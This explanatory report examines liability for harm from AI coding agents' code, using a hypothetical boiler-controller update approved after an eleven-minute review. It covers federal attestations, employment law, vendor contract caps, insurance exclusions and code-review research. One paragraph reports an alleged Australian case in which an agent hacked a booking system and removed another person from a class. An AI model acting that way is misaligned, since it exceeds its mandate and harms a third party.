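MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million in March 2025. Its contracts with the Army and the Air Force required it to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information on its own computers. In January 2021 it reported a compliance score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

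The case against Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, is closer to the boiler company's because it concerned the security of software inside a product. Illumina paid $9.8 million in July 2025. The Justice Department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with security vulnerabilities, gave its product-security staff too few resources, and falsely claimed that its software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the machines, and said the claims were false whether or not anyone had. A former Illumina manager brought the case and received $1.9 million.

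Illumina settled without a finding of liability, and companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Neither its case nor MORSECORP's was about the common form or agent-written code, and no settlement announced so far appears to be based on the form. But both cases show that the Justice Department will pursue a company over its statements about its own security, even without a known attack. MORSECORP's case also shows the risk of leaving an old statement uncorrected. A company that stops scanning its code after signing the common form could face the same risk.

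### Why the White House dropped the requirement

Memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, issued by OMB's director (Vought, 2026), cancelled both earlier memos on 23 January. Each agency must now set its own requirements according to its risks, and must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. Agencies may keep using the common form, and their contracts may require a software bill of materials (a list of components) on request. For a cloud service, the list should describe the system that customers use.

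Vought said the old rules were "unproven and burdensome" and "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also said they did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The two-page memo gives no evidence that the rules put compliance ahead of security investments.

SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, replied that it had not found the form especially burdensome. In its view, any company with a mature security programme almost certainly follows the framework already and has the records to show it. The form asked vendors only to state that they followed the practices, not to document how. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too little of the framework. It also worried that if each agency now wrote its own form, the paperwork would take up time that vendors could have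 spent making software more secure.

CISA estimated that completing the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. That excludes the cost of adopting the practices, which could be large for a small boiler company with no security staff. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies asked further questions after receiving the form, and that companies with many products and versions faced substantial paperwork. The form let a company attest once for all its software, so part of that burden came from how agencies used it. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert and former government official, called the end of the requirement "a step backward".

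SAFECode has the better argument about cost, at least for the established vendors it describes. Vought has the stronger case in calling the process unproven, since SAFECode did not show that attestations had prevented any attacks. The form cost little to complete largely because companies did not have to provide evidence, but the lack of evidence also meant that it gave agencies little assurance. Checking the attestations would have addressed this weakness, but the administration had cancelled the plan to check them seven months earlier. Letting each agency choose its own approach does not solve the problem unless agencies ask for better evidence.

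Cancelling the memos did not excuse false statements that companies had already made. The government normally has at least six years to sue under the False Claims Act. A company that lied in 2024 could now argue that its lie could not have mattered because OMB itself considers the attestations worthless. The government could answer that in 2024 an agency generally could not have used the software without an attestation. If an agency asks for the form for a contract signed in 2027, when it doesn't have to, that is fairly good evidence that it cares about the answers.

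### What agencies have asked for since

After the memo, Covington's lawyers wrote that it was uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes. There appears to be no public count of agencies that still require the form. On an undated page, NASA SEWP, a purchasing programme for the whole federal government, strongly encourages agencies to use the form. But the page describes attestations as compulsory, so it probably predates the change.

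Some of the newer demands are for evidence about the product itself. In July 2026 CISA published a revised baseline for what a software bill of materials should contain, according to *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026). Agencies can refer to the baseline when they request this list of components. The list would help the boiler company's customer find a vulnerable library, but it would not show whether anyone reviewed the 1,200 lines the agent wrote.

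FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, has also introduced new rules on vulnerabilities. *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on Federal News Network, predicts that providers with the best evidence will do better than those with the fewest reported problems. If that is right, a record of what a reviewer found and how the company fixed it will help a provider more than an approval with no comments.

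The Defense Department also still relies on signatures. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in a programme that requires a senior official at each contractor to affirm every year that the company meets its cybersecurity requirements. The programme covers the contractor's networks, not the code in its products. For software, SAFECode points to a Defense Department guidebook that has adopted the SSDF, and urges other agencies to use the framework too.

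### What the boiler company could truthfully attest

Suppose the federal agency that buys the boiler controllers in January 2027 chooses to require the common form, and the company's chief executive signs it. The attestation also covers the 1,200-line update in February, which the employee approves after eleven minutes, so the company must still follow the practices when it releases that update.

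The table compares statements the company might make about that update. The first two come from the common form, and an agency or a salesperson might add the others.

| Statement | Could the company truthfully make it? |
|---|---|
| "We check for vulnerabilities before every release" | Only if it ran a security scan or a comparable check. Tests of whether the heating works are not enough |
| "We keep records of where our code came from, as far as feasible" | Probably, if it kept the commits and the log of the agent's session |
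| "An employee approves every change" | Yes, if the company made no exceptions |
| "A qualified person thoroughly reviews every change to a safety function" | Almost certainly not |
| "We know of no unfixed vulnerabilities" | Yes, if nobody at the company had noticed the security hole |

If the company scanned the update and dealt with the results, the chief executive's statement on the common form would be true even if the employee had approved the code without reading it. If the company skipped the scan, a week of careful human review might count as a "comparable process", but an eleven-minute review would be hard to defend as one. A single missed scan might not disprove "consistent use", but a decision to stop scanning because the agents were producing code too quickly would, and the company would then have to notify the agency.

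A scan would probably have found at least one issue for the company to address. Villa reports that unverified AI-generated code contains roughly 1,200 security issues per million lines, or one or two in a change of this size. Many such issues are minor, but the company declared that it had a policy for handling them, and an investigator would ask to see the scan results and what the company did about them.

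The eleven minutes would matter much more if the agency had added its own requirement for a qualified human reviewer, which the form's instructions allow. The approval log would then be evidence against the company. One hurried approval might be an exception, but the log also shows the time of every other approval, so an investigator could work out whether the company rushed them all.

The dead-sensor fault would not make the attestation false either, because the form covers security, not whether the software works. Even the security hole would not prove the attestation false, since a company can follow every practice on the form and still miss a vulnerability.

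If the attestation was false, the company would be the main target under the False Claims Act. The chief executive would risk prosecution only if they knew it was false. The engineer who clicked "approve" did not make a statement to the government by doing so, and would normally face neither kind of case. They could become liable if they helped create false evidence, for example by recording security checks they knew nobody had done.

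The tenant would receive nothing from a False Claims Act case, because the money goes to the government and any whistleblower. The whistleblower could be the employee who approved the code, who knows how long the reviews took and whether anyone ran the scans. The Act bars the company from punishing that employee for reporting suspected fraud.

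## How employer, engineer, agent maker and insurer divide the loss

Once the boiler company has paid the tenant, it will try to recover some of the cost from the employee who approved the code, the maker of the coding agent, or its own insurer. Employment law protects the employee from most of the loss, and the agent maker's contract limits its share to a small sum, so the company depends mainly on its insurance.

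### Why the employer pays first

A US employer can be vicariously liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. The tenant must show that the approver was an employee, was careless, and was doing the company's work at the time.

An engineer who reviews code is rarely acting outside their job, and breaking a company rule does not usually change that. An engineer who skipped a required test, or used a coding agent that the company had banned, would normally still be doing the company's work. The company would have a better defence against liability if the engineer had planted a fault out of a private grudge.

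The tenant can sue both the company and the employee and collect the full amount from either, but only once. If the company is a start-up that goes bankrupt after the accident, the tenant may be able to collect only from the employee.

### What the employer can recover from an employee

The traditional common-law rule allows an employer to recover from an employee what it has paid because of that employee's carelessness. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords ruled for the company. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with someone or acted wilfully.

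California law gives employees more protection. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to cover the necessary losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, and employees cannot waive this right. If the tenant sued only the approver, the boiler company would normally have to pay for the approver's lawyer and any damages. The law does not protect an employee who follows an instruction they believe is unlawful.

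Section 2865 of the same code makes employees liable to their employer for "a culpable degree of negligence". The two sections are hard to reconcile. A sensible reading is that the employer bears the cost of ordinary mistakes and can recover from the employee only for something much worse. An eleven-minute review that broke no company rule looks like an ordinary mistake, especially if managers knew that reviews were usually that short.

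German labour courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence and normally everything for intentional harm. For ordinary negligence, the court splits the loss, taking into account the employee's pay, the risks of the job and whether the employer could have insured against the damage. A grossly negligent employee can be liable for the whole loss, but courts often reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's wages. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court upheld an order for a cleaner to pay €3,840, a year's wages from her part-time job, after she pressed the wrong button on a medical scanner and caused damage that cost much more than that.

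These limits apply between employer and employee, so they do not reduce what a German employee owes the tenant. The employee can require the employer to take over its share, but that right is worth little if the employer is insolvent.

Even where the law allows it, an employer has good reasons not to sue the engineer. Few engineers could repay a large loss, and a lawsuit would let the engineer show how little time the company allowed for reviews. It might also lead other engineers to refuse to approve anything.

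Dismissal is cheaper and more likely. Most Californian employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not unlawful, such as retaliation against a whistleblower. In Germany, an employee who has worked for more than six months at a company with more than ten staff is legally protected against unfair dismissal. An employer there usually has to give a warning before dismissing someone for careless work, so one hurried approval would probably lead to a warning.

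### When the approver is a freelancer

Neither section 2802 nor the German limits on employee liability normally protects a freelance engineer. The company can sue the freelancer for breach of contract over an inadequate review, and the contract may require the freelancer to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses from other people's claims. Freelancers can protect themselves by negotiating a cap on their liability, buying professional insurance, or both.

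In California, an approver with a freelance contract might still be entitled to section 2802's protection. State law presumes that a worker is an employee unless, among other things, the work is outside the hiring company's usual business, and reviewing code for the company's own product is hardly outside its business. The law has exceptions, including one for licensed engineers, to whom an older and more flexible test applies.

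A client's lawyer or an insurer would probably be as unwilling as a licensing board to let a licensed consultant blame the agent. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an ACEC Research Institute study of US engineering firms, reports that clients, insurers and lawyers all held the engineer responsible, but the study is based on 21 interviews, which is too few to measure opinion across the profession.

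### What the agent makers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models and tools, require customers to evaluate whether the output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), the contract for the coding agent Devin, has nearly the same clause. It also disclaims all liability for the customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output", so Cognition's position would be the same whether the boiler company's employee read every line or none.

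Other makers also leave the checking to customers. GitHub's customers keep "all responsibility" for their code, including any Copilot suggestions they use, according to a copy of the terms recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers the coding tool Cursor (now called Grok Build), has a separate clause for customers who let the tool run code without anyone confirming it. These customers accept all the risks, including outages and security holes, and are responsible for providing safeguards and tests.

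OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. That clause covers "dots and related agentic features" and does not name OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But the May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business agreement already made customers solely responsible for how they used any output.

The table compares the main financial terms. The cap is the most that a customer can normally recover from the maker.

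| | Anthropic | Cognition | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the code works | None | None | None | None |
| General cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Exception to the cap for gross negligence | None stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indemnity if the agent's code infringes intellectual property | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, under the service terms | Yes |
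| Indemnity if the code injures someone | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI replaced its 2025 agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). ConductAtlas gives the same 12-month cap in a summary of OpenAI's business terms.

These indemnities cover claims that the tool or its output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright or a patent, so they would not help with the tenant's burns. Anthropic also excludes infringement claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes to the code or from combining it with other technology. Software inside a boiler controller always runs alongside other software, so the company could face an argument about which part caused the infringement.

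Cognition's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims that the service infringes someone's rights but excludes claims arising from "Customer Data", which the contract defines to include the agent's output. A customer sued over code that Devin copied may therefore have no indemnity.

Cognition makes a much larger promise about productivity. *The AI Productivity Guarantee* offers eligible large customers up to $10 million in free usage credits if Devin delivers less engineering value than they consume. Cognition estimates that value from the hours a human engineer would have needed. The guarantee would not reimburse the boiler company for the tenant's injuries, and usage credits would be less useful to the company than cash.

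### A ban on dangerous uses

The boiler company might have broken its contract just by giving this job to Devin. Cognition prohibits "High Risk Activities", meaning those where the use or failure of its services could cause death, injury or environmental damage. Its examples include life support and autonomous vehicles.

Cognition has the stronger argument on the wording, because the definition covers "use" as well as failure, and using an agent to write a burner's safety cut-off can plainly lead to an injury. But Cognition's examples let the company reasonably argue that this rule concerns equipment that depends on Devin while running, and the boiler would keep working normally if Devin went offline.

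If Cognition is right, it owes the company nothing for the accident. If the tenant sued Cognition, the company might also have to indemnify it, because customers must cover claims based on unauthorised uses. Cognition generally caps this indemnity at twice the previous 12 months' payments.

A business that makes boilers, brakes or medical devices should read this clause before choosing an agent, because a prohibited use remains prohibited even if an engineer carefully approves the finished work.

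### Claims that a contract cannot block

The tenant never agreed to the agent maker's terms, so the cap does not limit the tenant's own claim against the maker.

The boiler company agreed to the cap, and EU product law gives it no general right to ignore such an agreement when it seeks a contribution from another liable company. A manufacturer can even waive its claim against a small software supplier whose defective component caused the damage.

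Contract law sets some limits on how far an agent maker can exclude or cap its liability. Californian courts do not enforce terms that excuse fraud or wilful injury, and generally do not let a company escape liability for its own gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either. These rules would help a customer if the agent maker knew of a dangerous fault and hid it, but not if the agent simply left a check out of the code.

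A German customer cannot assume that Germany's strict rules on standard terms will protect it, because Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with European customers. A single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. For a claim of a few tens of thousands of euros, legal fees could exceed the amount recovered.

The boiler company could also lose its claim against Anysphere by missing a deadline. Anysphere requires customers to bring claims under US state law within two years of the event behind the dispute. A tenant in Germany has longer to sue. If a court counted the two years from the faulty update or the accident, the boiler company's time could run out before it received the tenant's claim.

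The terms also affect who pays if the tenant sues the agent maker instead. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it, without a cap, for claims related to their content. That content included the agent's code, so OpenAI could have required the boiler company to cover the tenant's claim. Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, covering claims related to their inputs or to certain breaches of the terms. Anthropic could argue that the tenant's claim relates to the instruction given to the agent, but the boiler company would answer that it relates to the code the agent produced. If no indemnity applied, the 12-month cap could protect the boiler company too, because it limits both sides' liability.

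Large buyers can get better terms. In April 2026, the US government's purchasing agency approved a version of OpenAI's agreement in which the cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. It also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, but that is little evidence of bargaining power, because federal agencies generally cannot lawfully promise open-ended indemnities. A private company could reasonably ask for the injury exception, although a small boiler maker may not get it.

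### Strict liability or fault for agent makers

The case for making agent makers pay regardless of fault is strongest when nobody else could have prevented the harm. Axios describes an incident in Australia in which a user asked an agent to get them a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The person who lost the place had no way to check the agent, and the user had not asked it to hack anything.

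The case for holding the agent's maker strictly liable is weaker for approved code, because the boiler company had time to test the finished program on a real controller. But the agent had access to the repository, which would have shown that the code controlled a burner, so its maker cannot claim to be quite as remote from the product as a lathe seller.

Ryan Calo told Axios that even without strict liability, negligence law can push AI makers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who brings cases against AI companies, thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can largely hold them accountable while Congress is deadlocked.

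The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more to the tenant than to the boiler company. Anthropic's cap covers both, so even if a court held Anthropic strictly liable, the company could recover no more than a year's fees. For the company to recover more, lawmakers would also have to restrict such caps.

### Which insurance policy would pay

Companies often have several liability policies, and the type of damage usually decides which one responds.

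- General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to other people's property. It often includes accidents caused by products after their sale, so it is the natural policy for the tenant's burns. German companies buy similar cover as business and product liability insurance.
- Professional insurance for technology companies, often called errors and omissions cover, pays when faulty software or advice costs a customer money. Many of these policies exclude physical injury.
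- Cyber insurance pays for responding to an intrusion, restoring data and handling privacy claims. It, too, often excludes physical injury.

Both of these policies could exclude harm caused by the controller's security fault. If an intruder overheated the water and burned someone, the general liability insurer might refer the company to its cyber insurer, which might reply that it does not cover burns. The company should ask both insurers, preferably in writing, whether they would cover such an injury before one happens.

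Standard US general liability policies also cover employees for what they do as part of their jobs, so the insurer would normally defend the approver as well as the company. After paying a claim, an insurer can take over the company's rights against others, but it generally cannot sue someone it insures. It could sue a freelancer the policy does not cover, or the agent maker, though the cap would apply to the insurer too.

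Fines are harder to pass on. Many policies exclude them, and some countries do not allow companies to insure against them. The agent makers' indemnities do not cover them either, so the boiler company would probably have to pay any fine for the controller's poor security itself.

### What the AI exclusions cover

In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, which would include a customer's claim over faulty agent-written software.

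General liability exclusions followed in January 2026. They came from ISO, an organisation that drafts standard wording for US insurers. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Liability and Insurance*, describes three forms that insurers can add to a policy:

| Form | What it removes | Effect on the tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation linked to generative AI | Could remove cover |
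| CG 40 48 | Only cover for harms such as defamation linked to generative AI | None |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work linked to generative AI | Could remove cover, if the company's product insurance includes it |

According to Vaughan, about 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. By April 2026, several large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had applied to use the exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the applications.

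Vaughan goes too far in concluding that a company's existing insurance "almost certainly" does not cover harm from agent-written code. An exclusion applies only if the insurer has added it to the policy, and CG 40 48 leaves cover for physical injury in place. A regulator's approval of an exclusion does not show how many policies contain it. The boiler company has to check its own policy, especially at renewal, when new wording can easily go unnoticed.

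If the policy contains CG 40 47, the dispute would be over whether the burns arose out of generative AI. The insurer would say that an agent wrote the faulty cut-off. The company could answer that the code was ordinary software by the time it reached the boiler, and that the real cause was the failure to test it with a dead sensor. US courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, but they also interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. No court appears to have decided whether harm from agent-written code arises out of generative AI once an engineer has approved the code.

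The employee's approval would probably not restore the insurance cover, because it shows that a person accepted the code but does not change how the fault arose.

An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. A bot account or a "Co-Authored-By" line in the repository would make this easy, but leaving such marks out to avoid an exclusion would be risky. If a company has told its insurer that people write all its code, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse every claim under it.

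Specialist insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. Vaughan describes a policy from Testudo, a company launched in January 2026, that offers up to $9.25 million per customer for claims arising from generative AI's output. It covers physical injury from relying on AI guidance, but the tenant relied on a boiler, so the boiler company should get the insurer to confirm that the policy includes faulty code. The policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so the company could be left without cover if it cancels after the faulty update but before the tenant claims.

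### Dividing a $2 million loss

Suppose the tenant's injuries and the damage to the flat cost $2 million. The boiler company paid the agent maker $60,000 in the previous 12 months, and the maker's liability is capped at that amount. Under the boiler company's general liability policy, the company bears the first $50,000 and the insurer then pays up to $1.5 million. These figures are invented and exclude legal costs.

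| Outcome | Insurer pays | Agent maker pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance applies, and the claim against the agent maker fails | $1,500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| The insurance applies, and the agent maker pays its full cap | $1,500,000 | $60,000 | $440,000 |
| An AI exclusion applies, and the claim against the agent maker fails | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| An AI exclusion applies, and the agent maker pays its full cap | $0 | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |

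The second row assumes that the company, not its insurer, keeps the agent maker's payment. Even then, the insurance is worth 25 times as much to the company as the claim against the maker. That claim would probably fail, because the maker did not promise working code and left the customer to check it. The maker could also argue that compensation paid to a tenant is an indirect loss, which its terms exclude.

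In California, the employee would normally pay nothing, whichever row applies. In Germany, a court that found ordinary negligence might order an employee earning $90,000 a year to contribute around $15,000 to the company's share. For gross negligence, the contribution might reach a year's pay or more. A freelancer whose contract has no cap on liability could owe far more. If a court held them responsible for a quarter of the $2 million, they would owe $500,000, which is more than five years' income at $90,000 a year.

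The company would be much worse off if the same update scalded ten tenants. The total loss could reach $20 million, but the agent maker's cap could still be $60,000 for all ten claims, and liability policies usually limit the total they pay in a year. If the company went bankrupt, its promise to cover the employee's losses would be worth little, and the employee would depend on whatever remained of the company's insurance.

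## How many faults human review catches

The boiler company relied on one employee to notice faults that the agent and its tests had missed. Decades of research on code review suggest that a careful reader finds about half of the faults in a program, and that a hurried one finds far fewer.

### Inspections before coding agents

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described the formal code inspection, in which about four people studied a program separately and then went through it together at around 150 lines an hour. In one trial at an insurance company, inspections of a small program's design and code found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of its first six months in use. The true share may have been lower, because this figure leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

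Most code reviews are less thorough than a formal inspection. One person reading a pull request alone, for example, is doing an informal review. Steve McConnell's manual *Code Complete*, which Seemann cites as evidence that reviews work, collected results from many projects. Formal inspections typically found 45% to 70% of defects, and informal reviews found 20% to 35%.

How many faults reviewers catch depends heavily on how fast they read. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from a training course and found that programmers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of its defects. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and reported in 2006 that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. It advised reviewers to read at most 400 lines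 at a time and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, when attention fades.

Neither study assigned reading speeds at random, so part of the effect may come from people reading simple code quickly because it has few faults. Still, the two studies give similar limits, even though one was run by people with no product to sell.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a more recent experiment in which developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. Those who worked without AI found a median of 50% of the faults. They knew they were being studied and had no other changes waiting for review, so ordinary reviewers may do worse.

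### The boiler review at those speeds

The employee approved 1,200 lines in eleven minutes:

1,200 ÷ 11 × 60 ≈ 6,500 lines an hour

The employee reviewed the change at 109 lines a minute, more than 30 times the 200 lines an hour at which Kemerer and Paulk's programmers found most of their defects. Nobody reads safety code that fast with full understanding, so the employee must have skimmed the change or skipped most of it. At 200 lines an hour, the review would have taken six hours. A formal inspection at Fagan's speed would have needed eight hours of meetings, or 32 working hours for four people, plus preparation.

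Any estimate of how many reviewers an agent needs depends on an assumption about how much code it produces in a day, because there is no agreed figure. The 1,000 open-source changes assembled for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) have a median size of 189 lines. The table assumes that one agent submits ten changes a day, either of that size or as large as the boiler change.

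| Code to review | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Time at the boiler employee's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler change, 1,200 lines | 6 | 3 | 11 minutes |
| Ten median changes, 1,890 lines | 9.5 | 4.7 | 17 minutes |
| Ten boiler-sized changes, 12,000 lines | 60 | 30 | 1 hour 50 minutes |

A reviewer who can concentrate for four hours a day covers 800 lines at the slower speed of 200 lines an hour. Even the smaller workload would occupy more than two full-time reviewers for each agent, and many developers run several agents at once.

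*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Meta responded by letting software review and release some low- and medium-complexity changes and sending riskier ones to people.

### An experiment with hidden faults

The most detailed experiment on checking an agent's work is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Its 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

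They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there was a usable result, or 39%. Most of them did try to check the code:

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
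| Fixed the fault after recognising it this way | 26 |
| Fixed the fault by another route | 2 |

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the fault. Testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. Similarly, for the boiler fault, one test with no temperature is worth more than a hundred with ordinary temperatures.

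Participants who missed a fault rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the fault. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into making the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking found more faults.

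Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better.

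These were short exercises, and detection varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for agent-written code. Dissanayake and colleagues also had no group that checked code from a human colleague, and their participants might have missed just as many faults in that.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

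In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students watch the instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that usually drew attention to important events. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

The 2024 experiment with planted faults found a similar effect in programming. Developers working unaided found a median of 50% of the faults. Others started with a ChatGPT review that identified, on average, 42% of them. If this second group had kept those findings and caught half of the remaining faults, they would have found about 71%, but their median was also 50%. They mostly commented on lines that ChatGPT had already mentioned, and they did not save time. ChatGPT has improved since then, but a better AI reviewer could make people even less inclined to check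 the lines it doesn't mention.

People are often suspicious of code that they believe an AI wrote, so labelling code as AI-written can change how they review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label crediting an AI tool. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer in one complex passage. However, their eyes moved across it in the same way, which suggests that they did not read it more closely. The study did not measure whether the extra time helped them find faults.

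In another experiment, 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security vulnerabilities. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found that participants abandoned their first choice when they learned that an AI had written it, and preferred the human's fix regardless of technical merit. This preference is the opposite of automation bias, but it doesn't help reviewers find faults either.

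Where using AI is routine, labeling code as AI-assisted may not affect its ratings at all. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) randomly varied whether the author of a piece of code was said to have used AI, and whether the author was said to be a junior or a very senior engineer. Only seniority biased the ratings. An agent that works under a senior developer's account might therefore benefit from that developer's reputation.

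Developers' accounts of their own caution are weaker evidence. Okuneva reports in *The Cyber Resilience Act* that 96% of developers in a 2026 survey by the toolmaker Sonar did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Several of Khojah's participants said they read AI code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data did not support this.

People can therefore distrust AI in general and still trust a particular change too much. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that caution fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

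### Reviews and approvals in real projects

Studies of public repositories cover many more changes than the experiments, but they can count only what people recorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, the counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, so the 61% figure alone does not show that people check agents less than they check each other.

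The reviews differed more in content. In those same projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2% of comments on human-written changes.

More recent data show more human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The researchers warn that any comparison of how much independent review agents' and people's work gets depends on whether the developer who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

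Even if more changes get reviewed, each review may be lighter. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on comments about specific lines fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found the effect after controlling for the date and the size of the change, but only in 65% of reviewers.

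These reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which tasks agents do well. Neither study measured how many faults they missed, so the approval rates do not show which explanation is right.

Other figures on approval are just as hard to interpret:

- Projects merged 6,774 of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), or 61%. Some of the rest may have duplicated other work, so a rejection does not always mean that a reviewer found a fault.
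- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, while Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion. Counting bots' comments could explain part of the conflict, since AI tools wrote over 70% of the review comments in Duma's sample of agents' work.
- Researchers at a fintech startup had the approval records, but still had to ask its two engineers whether they read every changed line, as *Who Approved This?* (2026) explains.

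Faults that appear after merging are a better measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for merged changes that a later change specifically repaired within 30 days. In the first half of 2025, 3.7% of merged agent changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agents studied are now more than a year out of date, so the gap may have changed.

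*SWE-chat* (2026) found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities as code that people wrote alone. An automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and some of its warnings may have been false alarms.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides the best counterexample, a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and approved more of them without comment, yet the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. The human attention that was lost may have been catching few faults, or the automated reviews that replaced it may have worked. But the rate of later fixes includes only faults that someone has noticed, so the boiler's cut-off would have counted as a success until a sensor failed.

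### Why the agent's own tests prove little

One participant in Dissanayake's experiment ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. That assumption is risky even when a careful person wrote the tests, and riskier when the agent wrote them, because an agent tends to overlook the same cases in its tests as in its code.

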